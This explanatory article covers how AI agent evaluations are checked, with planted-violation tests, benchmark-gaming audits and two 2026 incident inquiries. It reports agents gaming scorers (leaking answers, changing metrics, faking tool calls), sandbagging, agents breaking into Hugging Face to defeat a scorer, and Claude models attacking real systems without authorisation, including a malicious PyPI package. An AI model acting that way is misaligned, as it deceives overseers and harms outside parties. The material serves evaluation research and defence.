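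n_eff measures how much independent information the judges provide, but it does not predict how accurate their vote will be. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled n_eff from 1.9 to 3.8, yet the majority of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3 percent). Voting did not help those three on 300 pairs from a safety data set, where they averaged 71 percent accuracy individually and 68 percent as a majority.

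These tests used pairs of responses, and the correlation may differ for judges of agent runs. Some apparent errors may also be faults in the labels, which would make every judge look wrong at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge. It lists disagreement among the human raters, shared training and overly literal reading as possible causes, but could not separate their effects.

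### Shared evidence

Two checkers can also fail together because they read the same false information, as when a faulty tool returns "refund issued" in run B. A judge from another company would still read that false message, but a query to the refunds table would show whether the refund was issued.

Wang and colleagues looked for unused evidence in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. The researchers estimate that an independent judge reading this evidence could have detected the error in 70 of the 95 runs. Claude annotated the runs and made these assessments, but no human checked the labels, and nobody reran the agents with such a judge. The estimate therefore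 shows where a judge could look, but is only weak evidence of how many failures it would prevent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the agent did not use, and that using a different model as the judge helps only if its errors differ from the agent's. They cite Zanolini's study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors worked through a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4 percent.

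## Testing the oracle and keeping the agent away from it

An oracle is a program or a prompt, so it can contain mistakes. These are easy to overlook because a wrong verdict looks like a right one. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests how agents recover from errors, describes 135 final checks that its software had generated and accepted. Of these, 76 referred only to values computed during the run, so a run could pass with wrong values if they were consistent with each other. Evaluators can find such mistakes by giving the oracle runs whose correct verdict they already know.

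### Runs with a known verdict

**An agent that does nothing must fail.** A do-nothing agent passed 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks. In the refund example, a do-nothing agent would pass the path check, as run B does, so the evaluator should apply this test to the state check and the path check together.

**A reference solution must pass.** *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) found that the supplied solution failed the benchmark's own tests in 2 of 202 tasks. If no reference solution exists, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a task that no agent passes as a sign of a broken task or grader. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, though their ranking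 hardly changed.

**The oracle must accept different correct solutions.** To test this on the refund task, the evaluator could collect runs by several models, including some that refund before cancelling or look the customer up by email address, and have a person confirm that the runs are correct.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They used two language models and, for 104 of the runs, two groups of people. In 16 runs the agent had done the task but the benchmark's check had rejected it. In another 7 the task was impossible, for example because a website no longer worked. These 23 runs are 15.3 percent of the recorded failures (95 percent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0 percent).

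Dong and colleagues found no wrong rejections among the 24 runs from WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow. But they looked only at failures, so they could not detect runs that a benchmark had wrongly accepted, and WorkArena does wrongly accept some runs.

### Planted violations

Since the 1970s, software testers have measured test suites by mutation testing. They make a small faulty change to a program and see whether the tests detect it. To test an oracle in the same way, an evaluator plants a violation in a correct run:

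1. Take a correct run and make one edit that breaks one rule.
2. Replay the edited actions in a fresh environment, so that the tool outputs and the final state are genuine.
3. Confirm by separate means that the violation occurred.
4. Apply the oracle to both the edited run and the original.

The edit should break only one rule, because a test suite can catch a combination of faults and still miss one of them when it occurs alone (*Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, 2026). The original run serves as a control, as it did in Mohammadi's test of judges.

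*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) lists useful edits for testing judges and path checks: removing a successful call, moving a call to after the final reply, replacing a successful result with an error, or adding a claim about something the agent never did. Each edit has a matched control. The control for the false claim is a similar claim that the record supports.

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, planted violations in two benchmarks that use state checks. The checks rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the edits in the other nine were harmless. The checks did much worse when the agent completed the task but also did something extra. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from each coworker who still owes a share of a dinner. The tests match requests to coworkers but do not count them, so a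 run that asks the same person twice passes.

Repeating the last action produced 39 passes in 48 AppWorld tasks, but in 33 of those passes the repetition added no records that AppWorld counts. Only the other 6 were confirmed misses, which shows why the third step matters. In WorkArena, a script on the web page sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the check ran only after submission, it accepted all 36 runs with an extra change. Abrich chose the edits after reading the checks' source code, so these results show that the gaps exist but don't measure how often agents make mistakes that the checks miss.

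Results also depend on the type of fault. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) planted 7,384 faults in code for graphics processors, and a benchmark's official check caught 83.1 percent of them (6,136). It caught 91 percent of ordinary arithmetic faults but only 21.4 percent of numerical precision faults, because its tolerance for rounding errors was too loose.

Who chooses the faults also affects the result. Violations written to match an oracle's rules show whether those rules work, but not whether any are missing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) therefore also used a general mutation tool that was not based on its checker's rules. In a small artificial domain, the checker missed 225 of the 229 faults that changed the tools' behaviour. No rule existed for 119 of the missed faults, and a rule existed for another 86 but the test inputs never triggered the faulty behaviour.

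### Forty planted violations in the refund task

Suppose the airline's oracle combines the state check, the path rules and a search of outgoing messages for card numbers, which it recognises as sixteen digits in a row. The evaluator takes 40 correct runs with different customers and amounts and plants one violation in each:

| Planted violation | Runs | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Refund left out | 8 | 8 |
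| Second booking cancelled | 8 | 8 |
| Identity check removed | 8 | 8 |
| Export of card numbers attempted | 8 | 8 |
| Card number sent in a message | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 34 |

In the six runs that the oracle misses, the message contains the card number with spaces between the digits. The detection rate is 34/40, or 85 percent. For a rate p measured on n runs, the Wilson method, which Dong and colleagues also use, gives the confidence interval

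[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.85 and n = 40, the interval runs from 71 to 93 percent.

This interval assumes that the 40 runs are independent, but they may not be. In Abrich's tests, variants of one task with the same type of edit got the same verdict in 107 of 109 groups. The table shows a similar pattern, with four types of violation always caught and nearly all the uncertainty in the fifth. The rate for that type alone is 2 in 8, with an interval from 7 to 59 percent.

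The overall rate also depends on the evaluator's decision to plant eight violations of each type. If half of all violations in real use were card numbers in messages, the oracle would catch about 62 percent. The evaluator should therefore report the rate for each type. The evaluator could easily fix the fault with card numbers by making the oracle ignore spaces. The repaired oracle would then need a new set of violations, because catching the six known cases would not show that it recognises a number written with dashes.

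The 40 original runs measure the oracle's false-alarm rate. Even if the oracle accepts them all, the true rate could be as high as 8.8 percent. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, so its true rate could be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, if 5 percent of runs were faulty, 45 percent of the judge's rejections would be false alarms.

### Scoring the same run twice

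An oracle must give the same verdict each time it scores the same run. This requires the evaluator to save the evidence as well as the score. Houlamy and colleagues store the evidence for every test so that anyone running the evaluation can recompute the verdict later. Language-model judges can give different verdicts on the same run, as one of Mohammadi's did after a software update.

Code can also give different verdicts on the same files. One program in the study by Houlamy and colleagues had parts that ran at the same time in an unpredictable order, so the same files passed once and failed once. Scoring may also disturb the environment. Abrich cites a study in which more frequent grading turned 17 of 142 published AppWorld successes into failures. Agreement between runs is only a minimum requirement, because a faulty script can repeat the same wrong verdict every time.

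### Agents that optimise for the score

For an ordinary program, the share of planted faults that the tests catch is a reasonable guide to the share of similar real faults they will catch, because the program does not look for weaknesses in its tests. An agent, however, may be trying to get a high score, or its training may have rewarded whatever the oracle accepted. If it finds one type of violation that the oracle misses and that makes the task easier, it can commit that violation in every run, so a detection rate of 85 percent offers little protection.

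An agent can be rewarded for faulty behaviour without intending to cheat. Abrich points out that three published training methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests. A run with a duplicate payment request would receive the full reward, so training would not correct an agent that sends duplicates.

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve published machine-learning models. In a pilot study, the agents worked directly in the original research code, where they had access to the scoring, and they gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks. For example, they used the test data to choose a model, reported results for only a favourable part of the test data, or changed the metric.

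The researchers then gave the agents only training and validation data, had a separate agent score the work on held-out data, and had a third agent audit the record. The auditors flagged no gaming in any run on the 25 tasks of the final benchmark. This result is credible because they had recognised every known case of gaming from the pilot. But the researchers had also repaired unclear metrics and data splits, so the separation may not fully explain the result.

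### The trust boundary

The trust boundary separates what the agent can influence from what the evaluator relies on. The agent's side includes its files, its messages, the programs it started, and any code it wrote that the evaluator will run. The expected answers, the scoring code and the verdict belong on the evaluator's side.

**Evaluators should score an agent's work outside the agent's environment.** This is difficult when the work is a program, because they have to run it to test it. Even in a fresh environment, the program could interfere with the tests and report that they passed. Houlamy and colleagues solve this problem with SplitBench, a system that copies the agent's files into a fresh environment and runs them on the test inputs there. Only a trusted grader outside that environment has the expected answers. In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so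 that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". The test environment receives the expression and returns a value, and the grader compares that value with "ace", so a false report that the test passed has no effect.

Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks. The new and original graders agreed in 98.7 percent of 1,374 comparisons on the same work. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the tasks without solving them. It succeeded in 64 of 307 completed attempts, but never through a flaw in SplitBench. It exploited weak tests carried over from the original benchmark in 47 cases and used answers that were already public in 12. The researchers had told it not to attack the container or the network controls, so the experiment did not test those barriers.

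**The evaluator should read the state through a channel the agent cannot write to.** The airline's evaluator should query the database through its own account after the agent has stopped. For path checks, the server that runs the tools should keep the log. Evidence stored on the agent's side can disappear even without tampering, as WorkArena's flag did. When Abrich stored the flag outside the web page, the check rejected all 12 runs with an extra change and accepted all 12 correct ones.

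The answers need to be out of the agent's reach online as well as in its files. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which customer records belonged together. The agent found the benchmark's public repository and downloaded the answers. Its output had the right format and content, so the scorer gave it full marks.

**The evaluator should treat the agent's output as data.** It should parse the output in a strict format, limit its size and never execute it with the grader's privileges. If a language model judges the output, clear markers should separate that text from the judge's instructions. These markers reduce the risk that the text will manipulate the judge, but do not eliminate it.

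Zheng and colleagues estimated how much isolation helps by examining 419 episodes of gaming in 178 task packages. For four kinds of flaw, including visible answers and scoring files that the agent could change, a separate scoring environment would have prevented the gaming in 82 to 95 percent of the affected packages. No isolation measure helped with scorers that treat a crash as a pass, or with criteria that accept work without checking that it meets the purpose of the task. Planted violations can help find both of these faults.

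### BenchJack

BenchJack, an automated auditor introduced in May 2026, looks for such flaws before an agent does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, derived eight classes of flaw from past incidents and turned them into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions. The remedies below come mostly from the checklist:

| Class of flaw | Remedy |
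|---|---|
| Agent and evaluator share an environment | Score elsewhere, and copy the agent's work out first |
| The agent can reach the answers | Remove them from its files and restrict its internet access |
| The evaluator executes text from the agent | Parse the text in a fixed format |
| The agent's text can instruct a judge | Mark it as data and compare the verdict with rule-based checks |
| Text matching is too loose | Require close matches, and test with wrong answers |
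| The scoring logic has gaps | Run an agent that does nothing on every task |
| The evaluator trusts output the agent could have altered | Make scoring files read-only and verify them before use |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | Grant only what the task requires |

Designers following the checklist also attack the whole evaluation before releasing it. BenchJack automates this with a coding agent that maps how the benchmark computes its scores, searches for the eight classes of flaw, and builds an attack to confirm any it finds. The attack must use the official evaluation procedure and only information and actions available to an agent under test.

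Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, WebArena and OSWorld. It found 219 flaws and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without doing the tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the attack worked on fewer than 90 percent of tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. One flaw in a shared environment can matter more than dozens in individual tasks, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of risk.

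The researchers then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original attacks almost stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. Only four of the repairs reduced the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable because the agent's work and the scoring still shared an environment, a design flaw that small repairs cannot fix.

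For the four benchmarks where repair had worked best (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), the researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair three times. The share of vulnerable tasks fell from near 100 percent to under 10 percent, and to zero for WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further attacks on those two, but a stronger attacker might still find one.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports a lower figure. Leading models could game 16 percent of the 1,968 terminal tasks in its audit. According to Abrich, these models saw only the task description, whereas BenchJack studied the benchmark's code in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to what an uninformed agent might find by itself, and the higher one to what an agent could do if it knew how the scoring works.

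### Scores that could be gamed and scores that were

BenchJack's results prove that an agent could get a near-perfect score without doing the work, but not that any agent on a leaderboard did so. Abrich checked whether duplicate payment requests had raised scores in AppWorld's published baseline results, where 249 runs created a payment request and 29 of them repeated the same call. None of the 89 successful runs contained a repeat, so the duplicates had not raised any scores in this data. However, the runs did not include the two tasks whose checks he had found faulty.

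Establishing whether an agent has gamed a test requires examining its runs. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported a score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the projects' version history.

Zheng and colleagues found gaming in 314 of the 456 runs they examined closely (69 percent). They had selected these runs from more than 31,000, and some came from experiments that deliberately provoked gaming, so the figure does not measure how common gaming is. The study is more useful for distinguishing whether a task can be gamed from whether an agent gamed it. In the task with the customer records, one agent downloaded the answers and another worked honestly from the files provided, but both received full marks.

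BenchShield distinguishes such runs by recording events in the evaluation software as well as in the transcript. In a test on 144 runs, it gave a verdict on 126, and 96 percent of those verdicts were correct. A language model given only the transcript, the task and the score was right 36 percent of the time. In the gamed runs, the first attempt at gaming the evaluation typically came 60 percent of the way through, after legitimate work, so checking only the beginning or the final answer would miss it.

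### The cost of secrecy

An agent cannot tailor its work to a check it has never seen. In the attacks on SplitBench, Claude passed 16 percent of completed attempts when it knew only the general design, and 25 percent when it could also read the grading code. Most of the additional passes came from exploiting weak tests. The comparison is rough because Claude's own safeguards stopped more of the attempts made without the grading code.

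Publishing the test code helps honest reviewers as well as attackers find weak tests. Yu and colleagues could write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified because the original ones are public. If a check is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it rejects valid solutions or ignores side effects, and have to trust the organisation that runs it, which may also be the agent's developer.

Better checks reduce the need for secrecy. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) used a weaker model to find and repair flaws in graders. The repairs substantially reduced successful attacks by three stronger models, even when the attackers could read the grader's source code. Houlamy and colleagues keep only SplitBench's test data and a random seed secret, and the rest can be public.

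The airline could similarly publish its policy, its state check, its path rules and their detection rates, while keeping the test customers and refund amounts secret. It could publish the old cases whenever it introduces new ones. Until then, outsiders could inspect the rule for calculating a refund but could not tell if a hidden amount was wrong, so an independent auditor would also need access to the hidden cases.

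## Behaviour for which no automatable oracle exists

In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists or if applying one would be too difficult in practice. She argued that this is the usual situation and that testers rely on partial oracles, which recognise some wrong answers without supplying the right one. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives the example of a tester who doesn't know offhand what 1.465732 times 2.74312 is, but can reject an answer of 7,000,000. (It is about 4.)

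State checks and path checks are partial oracles in this sense. Three situations can leave an evaluator of agents without even a partial oracle for the question at hand:

- No recorded evidence settles the question. Two runs can look identical although one agent made a mistake and the other did deliberate damage.
- People dispute the standard, or nobody has written it down. An agent might report a suspected fraud to the police when its company has no policy on such reports.
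- A verdict is possible but costs too much or comes too late, as when an agent writes software with a weakness that an attacker finds a year later.

### The argument about motive

Suppose the agent in run C of the refund example cancelled the customer's second booking because it confused two similar booking numbers. A different agent cancels the second booking on purpose, to harm the airline, and leaves the same messages, tool calls and final database. The argument that no automated oracle can tell them apart has three premises:

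1. An automated oracle computes its verdict from recorded evidence. If e(a) is the evidence left by run a, then D(a) = d(e(a)) for some function d.
2. An accidental run a and a deliberate run a′ can leave the same evidence, so that e(a) = e(a′).
3. The right answer differs between the two runs, so that G(a) ≠ G(a′).

The first two premises imply that D(a) = D(a′), and the third implies that D is wrong about at least one of the runs. A probabilistic oracle has the same problem because it assigns both runs the same probability. The argument also applies when an agent fails a test of dangerous skills, because an agent that lacks the skill and one that deliberately underperforms can give the same wrong answers.

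This argument applies to human judges too. A person who reads the same record that the code checks has no additional evidence and must also treat the two runs alike. People can do better only if they look for further evidence or know something relevant that is not in the record.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on what the evaluator is asking. If the question is whether run C was acceptable, the answer is no for both agents, because the customer lost a booking he wanted to keep. Motive matters when deciding what to do next, because clearer booking numbers would help the confused agent but would not stop the saboteur. The evaluator also has to consider motive in a test of dangerous skills, because the purpose is to find out what the agent could do if it tried.

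Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it does not specify what counts as evidence. The evaluator can add other runs or measurements from inside the model, and with that evidence, runs that looked identical may turn out to differ.

The evaluator could vary the conditions by giving the two bookings very different numbers and repeating the task. An agent that had confused them should now cancel the right one, while a saboteur might still cancel both. The watched-versus-unwatched comparisons use the same method to test for a different cause. The method fails against a saboteur that does damage only when it will look like a mistake, because that agent also behaves well once the numbers differ. It can distinguish two causes only if they lead to different behaviour under some condition that the evaluator thinks of and can reproduce.

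An evaluator who suspects that a model is underperforming can give it a reason to do well, improve the instructions or train it on a few examples. A high score then shows that the model has the skill, though the training may have taught it part of that skill. The model may still have the skill even if every attempt produces a low score.

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. If two agents have different motives, the difference must exist somewhere in the model or its input, so a complete record of both would contain it, and Premise 2 would be false. But nobody can yet reliably read motives from activations. Researchers would have to test any method for doing this on models whose motives they already know, such as models trained to underperform. Success on those models would not guarantee success on a model that acquired the same motive in another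 way.

Two inquiries in 2026 faced these problems in real incidents. One relied mainly on what the agents had written, and the other could also repeat and alter the runs.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July and August 2026, Greenblatt and two staff members of METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating why its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

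The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. According to the records, agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found the message board and shared what they had learned. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

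From the agents' actions alone, the attack looks pointless, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to compute the correct flags, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. Their reasoning shows that they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way, so they wanted to find out how it worked and how to deceive it.

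To study motive more systematically, the investigators had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. It could assign several reasons to each agent:

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
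| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose a primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent of agents, and for about 30 percent it chose solutions or other agents' records. The investigators consider many of these cases ambiguous. An agent that searches for records of earlier attempts may want to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer treated those attempts, and the search looks the same either way. This is a real example of premise 2, and the ambiguity remained even though the agents' reasoning was available.

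The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The first summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second review by the same model suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was.

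Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because about 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked. One agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The fakes that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find.

The investigators could not vary the conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. Their account of motive therefore rests mostly on what the agents wrote, though some of the agents' actions also support it. Several agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments from which the others would learn something about the scorer. An agent that takes that risk probably wants the information, or wants others to have it. These actions are good evidence that the group as a whole was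 trying to defeat the scorer, but weaker evidence of any one agent's motive, since some joined because another agent had told them to.

The inquiry did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to answer both questions and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

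### Anthropic's assessment of what its models believed

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic said at the time that the models appeared to have attacked the real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation.

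In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It acknowledged that it had relied only on the models' own statements, which did not justify so firm a conclusion. The logs showed what the models did. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. The logs also contain the prompts and the model's repeated statements that the internet around it was simulated, but deciding whether the model believed those statements required judgement.

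Anthropic first compared the model's reading of the evidence with that of fresh copies of the same model. The copies saw each tool output by itself, without the prompt stating that there was no internet access and without an unfinished task. They judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the incoming evidence as real in only 1 percent of actions. The comparison shows that the model could recognise such evidence, but not that it did so at the time.

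The researchers then restarted the runs from points just before harmful actions, after editing what the model had seen. They did the same for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target:

| Model | Edit to the record | Reruns in which the model acted on outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
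| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The two models had done similar things, but the edits affected them differently. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, so further proof of this made no difference, but it mostly stopped when it learned that it lacked permission. It seems to have attacked because it assumed, without checking, that it had permission. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75 percent of the time, but when they asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had.

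Mythos 5's results are harder to interpret. With the stronger signs, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it continued just as often. The model may continue regardless of how likely it rates the target to be real. Alternatively, it may stop only when nearly certain that the target is real, so raising its estimate from, say, 10 to 50 percent would change what it wrote but not what it did. The explicit line stopped the original attack, although in 22 percent of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

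In one run, a third model, an internal research model, recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When the researchers restarted the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns, and in none when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. The name therefore had an effect, but an evaluator who saw only the original run would have overestimated how reliably the model stops.

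The models gave unstable answers when questioned. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. The supposed audience should not have changed this rate if the answers simply reported a fixed belief.

Finally, the researchers used a tool that converts a model's activations into a written description. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated in 234 actions, but for 44 of these (19 percent) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool can invent content, and Anthropic says only that the result weakly suggests a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. Some descriptions of the model's answers to questions mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing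 out an argument for continuing, so the tool may just have summarised the text.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. The reruns are good evidence of recklessness, because acknowledging possible harm did not stop the model, but they are weaker evidence of what it believed during the original run. Each rerun also began with a record of the model's earlier misconduct, which matters because the model tended to continue what it was already doing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it in 90 percent of reruns when it came last, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

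Anthropic also tested new automated oracles, monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They missed the incident in the Mythos 5 run because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

### Disputed standards and late harm

More evidence does not resolve disagreement about what the agent should have done. Suppose the airline's agent notices, while handling a refund, that an employee has been sending refunds to his own bank card, and it emails the police. The log records who received the email and what it contained, but whether the disclosure was appropriate depends on how strong the evidence was, whether the agent could have told someone inside the company first, and whether an agent should make such a decision at all. The simulated audits in which GPT-5.5 emailed a regulator raise similar questions.

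The airline could write a rule that agents report suspected fraud only to its compliance office, and a path check could then enforce it. The check would establish only whether the agent obeyed the rule, not whether the rule was right. The rule would be wrong if, for example, the head of compliance were taking the money.

A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, but most open-ended research also depends on choices that no code can certify. Suppose an agent studies whether text reminders reduce missed flights and excludes March data because of a strike. Code can recompute the result and confirm that March is missing, but an expert has to decide whether the strike justifies the exclusion.

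Evaluators can still detect some unsound methods from the agent's log. If an agent tests twelve unrelated groups of passengers at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent, if reminders have no effect in any group. An agent that reports only the successful group misleads the reader, and an evaluator could see this from a log of all twelve tests. But an evaluator cannot tell from the log that the agent overlooked a better explanation if nobody else has thought of it either.

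Even when people agree completely on the standard, harm can be hard to check because it occurs later or outside the test environment. In a sealed copy of PyPI, Mythos 5's package would have been one new database entry. A state check could not have measured the harm, because there would have been no outside machines to install the package. Evaluators can often check the log for an earlier prohibited action instead, such as publishing code that collects credentials. This works only for harms that begin with a recognisable action, and it does not measure how much damage would have followed.

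Sometimes the evidence exists but nobody has looked at it. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August because its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2 percent) that an initial scan selected, which were still too many for any group of people to read.

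### People as oracles

When no automated oracle is adequate, Barr and colleagues write, the final source of information is a person, who may know informal specifications, expectations, norms and facts about the field. They say that one could, from a purely philosophical point of view, regard human oracles as both sound and complete. Correctness would then be whatever the person judges it to be, which is hard to maintain when two people judge the same run differently. Evaluators therefore need to measure how often people disagree.

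The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, relies entirely on human graders. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Graders therefore compare the agent's work with that of the professional who did the job, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three people grade each project independently, each giving one of three ratings and a written justification, and the majority rating decides the result.

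The graders agreed 94.4 percent of the time on whether the work was acceptable. When they compared two agents' work and could choose either one or a tie, they agreed only 56.9 percent of the time, though they chose opposite winners just 5.9 percent of the time.

These percentages are hard to compare, because graders who guess will also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

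Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The best agent in the original study completed only 2.5 percent of projects, so graders who rejected nearly everything would have agreed on nearly everything. The chance rate depends on how often individual graders accepted a project:

| Judgement | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
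|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable or not, if each grader accepts 3% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 0.04 |
| Acceptable or not, if each grader accepts 5% | 94.4% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| Which of two agents did better, if all three answers are equally common | 56.9% | 33% | 0.36 |

The high figure may therefore reflect little more real agreement than the low one. The two experts in OpenAgentSafety also agreed on 94 percent of runs, but their labels were more evenly spread, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.86.

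If agents complete more of the projects, acceptances and rejections will be more evenly balanced, and the same raw agreement will be much stronger evidence that the graders share a standard. But Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex and its faults harder to find. They suggest using more experienced graders and allowing more time for grading.

Agreement also doesn't prove that graders are accurate, because graders, like models, can share a misconception, such as trusting any chart that looks professional. Mazeika and colleagues checked all the agents' work that had been marked as successful, because a few wrong acceptances would have distorted their estimate of how much agents reduce costs. Such a check can find bad work that graders accepted, but it misses good work that they rejected.

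### Reducing the cost of human judgement

Mazeika and colleagues' graders took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a piece of work was acceptable. With three graders on each of the 230 projects used for scoring, testing one agent takes about 131 hours. The three graders together still need only 34 minutes per project, whereas the original professionals took 28.9 hours on average to do the work. Agent transcripts can be far more expensive to judge. Many of those in the METR inquiry ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly to have models read what the investigators could not.

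Evaluators can shorten the trace. For the refund task, code could keep only the customer's messages, the identity check and the calls that changed the database. To explain a violation, it could also replay the recorded actions repeatedly, leaving out a few each time, until it finds the shortest sequence that still breaks the rule. Questions about motive need more context. A reviewer who sees only the clearest signs that Mythos 5 was on the real internet lacks context, as did the fresh copies that judged each output by itself, and may conclude that the model must have known. If a language model chooses the excerpts, the reviewer also inherits its bias, as the METR investigators feared had happened to them.

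Another way is to read fewer runs. A random sample is enough to estimate how often something common happens, and the 100 messages that the METR investigators traced were enough to check their data. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic found four incidents in hundreds of millions of transcripts, and a reviewer who read a thousand at random would almost certainly have found none. For rare events, an automated filter has to select the runs for people to read. People can also read a random sample of the runs it discarded. If that sample contains violations, the filter is missing many more.

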